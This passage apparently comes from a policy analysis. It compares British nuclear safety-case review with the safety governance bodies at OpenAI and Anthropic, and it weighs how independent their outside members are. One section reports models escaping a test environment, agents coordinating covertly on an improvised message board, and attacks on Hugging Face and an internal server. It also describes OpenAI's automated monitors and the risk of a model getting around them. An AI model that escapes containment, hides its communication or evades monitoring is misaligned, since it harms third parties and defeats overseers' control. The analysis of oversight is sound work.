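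QinetiQ seemed suitable because it had not written the safety case and had the technical knowledge to test the argument. The customer probably felt safer with an independent adviser, but having one was worse than having none because it gave everyone else a reason to check less carefully. Sugden lists incompetence, complacency, cynicism and putting business before airworthiness among the safety case failures that Haddon-Cave identified.

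### The complaint that there is too much review

Haddon-Cave also thought that safety cases had become too long, too hard to understand and too dependent on outside consultants. The Taskforce made a similar complaint about the nuclear industry sixteen years later.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce observed in its interim report that most nuclear operators use the three lines of defence, with outside experts such as the nuclear safety committee as the third line. ONR then adds its own check. The Taskforce wanted a culture that puts real safety ahead of "paper safety", and streamlined decisions instead of long discussions in multiple committees.

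*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the Taskforce's final report (Fingleton, 2025), describes the mechanism in more detail. Some organisations are clear about what each line does, but in others responsibilities overlap, and several groups scrutinise the same risk while neglecting others. This has made safety cases longer and slower to approve. The extra length can make them less useful for safety because the people who need them can't find the important points. Companies then hire consultants to cope with the complexity, and the consultants have little incentive to reduce it.

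According to Fingleton, operators also become more cautious than anyone has asked them to be. They want approval at the first attempt because rework is expensive, and they rarely argue with the regulator because they fear delay or damage to their reputation. One operator told the Taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked it about the idea.

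Fingleton's clearest example of excessive caution is a radiation target for members of the public. British guidance treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. Under the standard model, each sievert of radiation adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Defenders of the target say ONR's inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. Fingleton responds that operators and inspectors treat it as a target in practice.

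The complaint is plausible, but the evidence is hard to check. Fingleton says the report does not directly reference consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Its most specific finding of duplicated safety case assessment concerns the defence sector, where the second and third lines both re-examined technical details that Rolls-Royce, the technical authority, had already controlled. It is less clear how common this is at civil sites. The radiation target comes from ONR's guidance, not internal review. In a costed case study, a decommissioning project at Winfrith in Dorset lost 12 months and about £8.5 million because of a change of regulator.

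The Taskforce does support some independent challenge. It recommends that ONR and the Environment Agency each appoint someone from outside a project's team to challenge decisions that are too conservative. Reviewers in the nuclear industry mostly look for reasons why something might be unsafe, and the Taskforce wants somebody to also ask whether a precaution is worth its cost.

Fingleton's proposed remedy for defence looks riskier. The first line would do most of the technical review, the second would check the process and assess selected high-risk areas, and the third would check management and governance. This would reduce duplication. But on Nimrod, QinetiQ failed to examine the technical content, and Haddon-Cave criticised audits that look only at process. If the second line selects the wrong areas for detailed assessment, a mistake by the first line could pass through all three.

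### How the government, ONR and engineers replied

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In its formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promises concise safety cases that operators own and understand, with new methods fully in place by summer 2027. It also commits the defence sector to realigning its three lines of defence. The government maintains that the changes are not deregulation.

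ONR has been cooperative. According to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), senior executives from site operators committed to simpler safety cases at a forum that spring. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive and chief nuclear inspector, supported the change and said that strong safety standards would always be maintained. S&P Global reported him as saying that the reset will require a different mindset from regulators and industry. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced in June that a single new guide had replaced two older ones on safety cases. ONR's agreement is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, because the government had already accepted the recommendations and expected ONR to help carry them out.

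Peter Bishop, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear control systems for many years, gave an independent response to the interim report in *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025). He thought the report made some valid points. He agreed that operators' reluctance to push back can lead to more complex designs, and said he had never seen an operator push back. But he had seen regulation work well, for example when a design was not accepted because it let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. The fault was caught on paper, before it could do harm. This example concerns regulation rather than a company's own reviewers, but it is a type of success that accident inquiries would not record.

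*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises a different worry, that the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. The UK government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security when it carries out its functions. After Davis-Besse, it seems reasonable to ask how a regulator will keep such considerations from affecting a decision to shut down a particular plant.

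### When challenge seems to work

Four failures are a small and biased sample, since an inquiry happens only when the reviewers have missed something. They may suggest what internal challenge needs to work, but don't show that a company that met all those needs would be safe.

Reviewers seem to need direct access to evidence that the operating team has not selected or interpreted for them. A quality controller found one of the three nuclear faults by comparing spreadsheets, nuclear material accountants found another by comparing quantities, and repair workers found the third when they came across a hole in the metal. No committee uncovered any of these faults by asking a good question about a paper. This supports having an internal regulator that can go anywhere and look at anything. It also suggests that the quality of a committee's review is limited by the information it gets from people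 closer to the plant.

Someone also has to piece together small signs of trouble, and Sugden describes how ONR now tries to do this for organisational culture. Inspectors sort minor observations under nine warning flags, such as complacency, missed learning and poorly managed change. In a pilot, a team of about 20 people covering two licensees' sites collected around 30 observations a month, both good and bad, for about a year and later looked for patterns. Internal regulators have used the flags too. The method addresses the problem at Davis-Besse, where many people each had one clue. Sugden reports how ONR developed and tested the method, but not whether it has prevented anything.

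An independent assessor needs a defined job and the time to do it. QinetiQ might have done better with a written instruction to read the reports, sample the hazards and state in its own words why each was under control. A company that hires an assessor can check fairly easily whether the job is being done by asking which documents the assessor read and what the assessor disagreed with. If the assessor has disagreed with nothing for several years, either the safety cases are excellent or the assessor is not examining them carefully.

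The reviewer's concern also has to reach someone who is able and willing to stop the work. According to Sugden, investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle accident found that NASA's safety and engineering functions had lacked authority and independence, and that communication had been ineffective. At Davis-Besse, the regulator had the authority it needed but still gave way on the date. A rule that sets in advance what must happen before operation continues may help, because nobody then has to argue for an expensive shutdown from scratch.

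Extra layers of review seem to help only if they cover different things. A second team that rereads the same document will probably miss the same things, and each team may relax because the other exists. The Taskforce would call this duplication, and Haddon-Cave might have called it false comfort. A site would probably benefit more from one assessor who tests the argument and one inspector who visits the plant to check whether it matches than from three groups that all review the text.

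## Who reviews safety decisions inside OpenAI and Anthropic?

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews safety evidence, the chief executive decides, and a board committee can stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other executive make most of the decisions, while a body of trustees chooses some of the company's directors. Neither company seems to have a close equivalent of the nuclear internal regulator. Outsiders know much more about the powers of these bodies than about how they have used them.

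### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

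Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be able to break into reasonably well-defended company networks on its own. Before deployment, staff run automated tests, using scores set in advance as signs that the model has crossed a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework. The SAG can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts or tests by an outside evaluator. In this example, it decides that the model has crossed the High threshold.

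The SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. For this model, OpenAI has to consider both malicious users and the possibility that the model causes harm on its own. It needs safeguards against the second danger even if only its own staff will use the model, as long as they use it on a large scale. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release.

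The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see the process, demand reports and review the decision. The board can reverse the decision.

This is close to the process Buhl and colleagues proposed. But the framework does not bar SAG members from reviewing work they took part in. A member who runs a safety team could presumably review a report by that team, which ONR would not count as independent assessment.

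### What the Safety Advisory Group can do

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that, under the first version of the framework, the company's preparedness team would write reports for the SAG and management, and the board could veto management's decisions. The 2025 version keeps roughly the same order of review.

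OpenAI's management appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, which management can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI also states that management can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by refusing to finish its review.

A nuclear licensee also appoints its own nuclear safety committee and can reject its advice, so neither feature alone discredits an internal review. But ONR can object to a member, and it learns of any rejected advice. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. It also promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the recommendations that management rejected.

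OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does more than advise. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The second power may be more important, because a model outside the framework does not go through this review. The covered cases include major releases, significant internal agents that advance the frontier, and changes that make an earlier report out of date. A minor update normally needs no new review unless its capabilities have increased unexpectedly.

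The SAG can ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to. OpenAI also asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice if the group wants managers to listen, but a nervous member could take it as a reason to ask for less.

The SAG also considers dangerous models that other companies have already released. If a competitor deploys a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. This has some logic, because withholding a capability achieves less once anyone can get it elsewhere. The same argument would not apply in a nuclear assessment, because poor safety at one reactor does not reduce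 the risk from another.

The framework has a fast track for the SAG to review reports, comparable to the urgent procedure in LC 13(11). OpenAI reserves it for a rapidly developing risk of severe harm, which should make it harder to use for rushing out a product.

### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a member when he joined the board in June. Employees, including Altman, therefore held six of the ten seats. The SSC could only make recommendations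 to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards.

In some ways this was more like a nuclear safety committee than what came later, because it gave advice and combined outsiders with insiders who knew the technology. However, the chief executive was advising the board on his own company's decisions, and several of the staff would have been reviewing their own teams' work.

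That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remained on the committee, while Altman and the employees left it. Company leaders would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases and send it regular reports on models before and after release. Together with the full board, the SSC could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

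This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the committee lost the people who knew most about OpenAI's systems. Kolter was now the only member who did machine learning research for a living. The SSC was to have regular contact with the safety and security teams, which would help, but it would still have to rely on employees to tell it what was happening.

In the September announcement, OpenAI also said the SSC would approve a planned framework for model launches. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and management decides on them in the usual way, though the board can reverse the decision. These may be two different frameworks. If they are the same one, the SSC's role in setting the rules had weakened by 2025.

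In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that made its business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the Foundation.

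The restructuring also put the SSC's authority into agreements with two state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, said the SSC could require safeguards and halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, including in connection with the SSC's decisions.

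ONR would not want a nuclear safety committee to have the SSC's power to clear a launch, because managers may be able to point to that clearance if something goes wrong. But this power also means the SSC does not have to persuade the people who want to launch the model.

It is less clear what the power covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The power presumably covers a decision to release a new model. It might also cover a decision to keep running a risky internal test, but an outsider would need to see the contract to be sure.

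Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend all of the Group board's meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and to the SSC. He too will be a non-voting observer on the Group's board. His appointment gives the SSC a second technical specialist, who can assess the evidence independently of Kolter.

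### What the committee is known to have done

The SSC reviewed the criteria and test results OpenAI used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for release in September 2024. The public learned little about the committee's work for more than a year afterward. In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until certain safeguards were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so because its proceedings were confidential.

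He also testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over the company's direction. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for more information or data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

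This is the best public evidence that the SSC affects what OpenAI does. But it is one member's account of his own committee, and he did not say which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Outsiders do not know how many releases the SSC reviewed in that period, so they cannot judge whether two formal requests is a lot. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

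The informal delays may be more informative than the formal ones. A committee that delays a launch because the data is incomplete is providing the kind of challenge ONR wants. It would be useful to know whether any of the committee's questions changed the safeguards as well as the launch date.

The decision to release GPT-6 Astra in 2026 had much higher stakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The SSC presumably cleared the release, since it exists to oversee such decisions. It is unclear what evidence the committee saw, whether it set conditions or whether any member objected.

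The SSC's part in holding back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is even harder to judge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The SSC may have requested the delay, but management may equally have decided on it, either on the SAG's advice or on its own, perhaps expecting the SSC to object. The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI can stop the release of a flagship model, but without more detail it should not count as evidence of the SSC's influence.

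### What the committee learns, and from whom

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, suggests that employees had several earlier chances to understand what was happening. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

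It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier events. If nobody did, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the danger came from testing an unreleased model. As with the leak at Sellafield's THORP plant, a committee cannot review a problem that nobody has reported to it unless its own people look for problems.

The SSC does not seem to have such people. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. This weakness was foreseeable when the restructuring was announced. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien at the time that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

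OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee is a reasonable choice because it is separate from the managers who ran the tests. But an investigator should also ask whether the SSC ought to have known earlier, and the SSC is badly placed to answer that.

OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that does part of an internal regulator's job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that watch models while they train or use tools, and pass suspicious behaviour to more sophisticated automated investigators. The system pages the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

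This gives staff close to the work a standing instruction to stop it, which is valuable because nobody has to win an argument about cost first. It also rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But the research team is one of the teams that respond, and OpenAI does not describe a separate route from those teams to the SSC. A nuclear internal regulator is separate from the teams doing the work, has its own reporting route, and also investigates matters that no alarm has picked up.

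### Astra and an out-of-date framework

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had not specified any. It had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it got one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. On 18 August it said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra workloads remained paused until they could meet stricter security requirements, while some that already met them went ahead. The announcement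 does not mention the SAG or the SSC, so it is unclear who made or reviewed these decisions. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as the company's main security document.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, and OpenAI released it two days later. That month, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI still had not updated the framework and argued that the company was improvising its safeguards when it needed them.

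OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it to specify adequate safeguards, not to publish them in a particular document. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so the company had written about them before release. Whether OpenAI followed the rule during August depends partly on when the rule began to apply. If a strong suspicion was enough to trigger it, some development continued while OpenAI was still working out the standard. If the rule applied only after a formal finding, OpenAI had until 1 September to finish that work.

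The critics have a stronger case about timing. People who write a safety standard when an expensive model's release depends on it are under pressure to write one that the model can meet. ONR's published assessment principles avoid this pressure because they exist before anyone has spent money on the plant.

OpenAI had promised only to review the framework at least once a year and possibly update it, so the document's age does not prove that the company broke a promise. But the framework no longer matched how the company was governed. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it did not mention the split between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, or the SSC's power to require safeguards and stop a deployment.

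At the end of September, OpenAI was still writing a replacement for at least part of it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices", which covered one stage of training. OpenAI said it aspired to safety cases and was building towards them, but admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

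By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The company said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Read literally, this is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers, though the wording may just be loose. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a full revision of the framework.

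In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says that this framework and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework watered down, saying that it does not make the SAG responsible for judging threat models, thresholds and safeguards, and that it mostly covers models released outside the company.

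California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the newer framework, but if the reading in *Not For Private Gain* is correct, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without breaching that framework. A nuclear licensee that bypassed a review required by its own procedures would probably breach its licence.

OpenAI Group also has to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. The restructuring was completed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the same time in 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its update in September. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the SSC used its powers, how the SSC heard about safety incidents, and what staff and money it has.

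### The disputed end of the preparedness team

The SAG and the SSC both depend on the people who test the models and write the reports. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in its Safety Systems organisation to develop threat models, run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.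 The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Constantin says nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The two sides disagree about whether those people, who share a manager, still count as a team.

It makes sense to put specialists close to the work, since a biologist and a security engineer need different tests and different colleagues. But some risks span more than one specialist's area. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Under the new arrangement, Jain or the SAG would presumably have to notice that combination, and both have many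 other things to do.

The old team was not independent in the nuclear sense either, so we can infer little about independence from the reorganisation. That team designed tests and thresholds and helped decide what safeguards a model needed. ONR would probably regard much of this as advice. The SAG can commission a second assessment from outside, but a permanent team that assesses the reports but does not help write them would be closer to nuclear practice.

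### Anthropic's trustees and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is one step further from decisions about individual releases than OpenAI's SSC, because its main power is to choose directors. In September 2023, Anthropic said that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the Trust elect and remove directors. The number of directors it can elect and remove grows as Anthropic passes set dates and funding milestones, until the Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic expected this to take at most four years.

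Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, which protects them from being replaced by a chief executive who wants more agreeable trustees. Anthropic did choose the first group, however. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

The special shares entitle the trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly change Anthropic. The trustees would learn of a planned merger this way, for example, but not whether a new model's safeguards work. For that, they have depended on the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

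Version 2 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in October 2024, gave most of the responsibility to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards and collected comments from inside the company and sometimes from outside. The chief executive and the RSO then decided whether to go ahead. If they decided to do so, they first had to share the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

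So the trustees saw the evidence in time to object but could not stop a release themselves. Their best response to a bad decision would have been to persuade the directors or replace some of them, though replacing a director takes much longer than launching a model.

Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024. Under version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, he interpreted the policy, made sure it had enough resources and received reports of violations. Staff could report anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the RSO could go to a member of the board. The RSO had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk.

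Kaplan had the technical knowledge and seniority to challenge other executives. But he also helped decide on releases and then handled complaints about whether the company had followed its rules. A nuclear internal regulator is supposed to stay out of the decisions it oversees. Sending complaints about the RSO to the board addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but an employee might still hesitate to tell the RSO that a launch he had approved was a mistake.

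Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and introduced regular Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models. It may also have changed who approves what, so some steps in version 2 may no longer apply.

A stock-market listing could affect either company's arrangements. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI is planning one for 2027 or sooner, and calls for confirmation that the Foundation's special shares and the SSC's contractual rights would survive it. The same question would arise for the Trust's Class T shares if Anthropic listed. Some new shareholders might want to change a structure that lets people with no financial stake choose many of the directors.

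Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft relied more on ordinary corporate management in the frameworks they published in early 2025. Google DeepMind had internal governance councils review its response to a dangerous capability. Meta let senior leaders decide whether to develop or release a risky model. Microsoft left that decision to executives responsible for AI governance, and said its framework was also subject to the company's independent internal audit and board oversight. Internal audit is the third line of defence that Schuett recommended. None of the three frameworks set up a body of outsiders with the SSC's power to stop a release.

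### The nuclear functions and their nearest counterparts

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on releases but consists of company leaders. The company also planned an advisory group called the Frontier Risk Council, which would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with its teams (Coulton, 2025). The council would add outside expertise in one field, but because it would work so closely with the teams, its role is probably more to help them than to challenge them.

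Everything in the Anthropic column comes from version 2 of the company's policy, except the Trust's power to elect directors.

| Nuclear function | Nearest counterpart at OpenAI | Nearest counterpart at Anthropic | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee with an independent member | SAG; planned Frontier Risk Council for cybersecurity | LTBT, which received release decisions and was consulted on policy changes | The SAG has no required outside member; the LTBT's main job is choosing directors |
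| Independent assessment of each safety case | SAG review, with an outside opinion if the SAG wants one | Comments from inside the company and sometimes from outside | No known rule at OpenAI that reviewers must have had no part in the work; at Anthropic, comments are not a full assessment |
| Internal regulator | Monitoring system, with staff who are expected to pause suspicious activity | RSO, who received reports of non-compliance | No known separate team that inspects the work and can go to the board; the RSO also decided on releases |
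| Board oversight | SSC, which can require safeguards or halt a release | Board of directors, some of them elected by the LTBT | The SSC has no known staff of its own; the LTBT cannot stop a release directly |

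## Are the outside members independent by the nuclear test?

At most two of the five people on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would count as independent under the rules for a British nuclear safety committee. All four current trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) probably would, although none has made a career in AI safety.

### What ONR counts as independent

Under ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on LC 13, committee members are not independent if they benefit, or are likely to benefit, from the licensee in any way other than the fee for sitting on the committee. That excludes the licensee's employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Someone whose employer does work for the licensee can count as independent only if effective internal barriers keep that person away from the work. Retired staff without an executive function can serve, but a retired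 employee cannot be the only independent member.

The test is about conflicts of interest, not character, so a professor who never asks a question passes it and a scrupulous director who is willing to be difficult fails.

The committee must also have the collective competence that LC 13(6) requires. This is hard to reconcile with independence, because the people who know most about a plant have usually worked for its operator.

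### OpenAI's committee, member by member

The SSC still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any other change, so the committee probably has five members, two fewer than LC 13 requires.

OpenAI Group builds and runs the models, so it is the closest equivalent to a nuclear licensee. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, every OpenAI Foundation director except Kolter also joined the Group's board when OpenAI restructured.

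| SSC member | Background | Tie to OpenAI Group | Independent by ONR's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer on its board | Probably, depending on his business interests |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and US government adviser | Non-voting observer; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Probably, if he kept no shares and Kolter also passes |
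| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Director | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of US Cyber Command | Director | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director | No |

OpenAI describes all the Foundation's directors at the time of the restructuring as independent, except Sam Altman, the chief executive. In ordinary corporate governance, "independent" usually means that a director is not an executive and has no important business relationship with the company. ONR is stricter, presumably because directors share responsibility for the company's commercial success. The directors' duty to put the mission first on safety questions should help, but a director who approves a revenue forecast still has to disregard it in SSC meetings.

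Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. If it does paid work for OpenAI, he has the kind of interest that ONR's test excludes. Christiano would then be the only independent member left, and his status would be in doubt as well because he is a former employee.

Neither man profits personally from the Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group, but the Foundation does. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A conscientious director might hesitate to delay a valuable model if that would leave less money for medical research. On a very strict reading, the Foundation is part of the licensee because it controls OpenAI Group, so nobody on the SSC is independent. ONR probably would not be that strict, since it lets a licensee appoint independent members from a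 sister company, provided the overall balance is right.

The committee has strong expertise in machine learning, alignment and cybersecurity. It appears to be short of expertise in biology, which matters because biological and chemical capability is one of the three kinds OpenAI tracks. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, was on the Foundation's board at the restructuring but does not appear to have joined the SSC.

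### Christiano's two roles

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that government role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal stops him from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government while he oversees OpenAI, but it does not limit his work for the SSC.

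Christiano's government salary is not a benefit from OpenAI, so the post does not count against him under ONR's test. The post does have drawbacks. The government loses a leading expert from its evaluations, and Christiano may already know confidential information about other companies' models that he cannot share with the committee.

OpenAI does not seem to have chosen Christiano for his agreeableness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can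 verify.

Christiano's appointment appears to fulfil a promise OpenAI made to the attorneys general that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the Foundation's board. The deadline was late October 2026, and in September, before the appointment, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not named anyone. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as a Foundation director and only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which would not have met the requirement. The Foundation's announcement mentions the commitments to the attorneys general but does not say that he is the promised second director.

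### Directors who are also customers

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two directors to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. The announcement of their appointment does not mention that the companies are customers.

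ONR's test would exclude both men as directors even if their companies bought nothing. Whether being a customer also matters depends on the terms. A bank that pays the normal price for software has no special favour to lose, but one with early access or a discount could lose it by annoying its supplier. Its managers may also have planned around the next model and want it on time.

Neither man is known to sit on the SSC, so the conflict bears only indirectly on release decisions. It still matters because both sit on the SSC's parent board. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgement when the mission and the company's financial interests diverge. It calls on OpenAI to publish its standard for independence and say which directors meet it.

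### Anthropic's trustees

The Trust should have five members but had four in late October 2026. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* names them as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah chairs the Trust.

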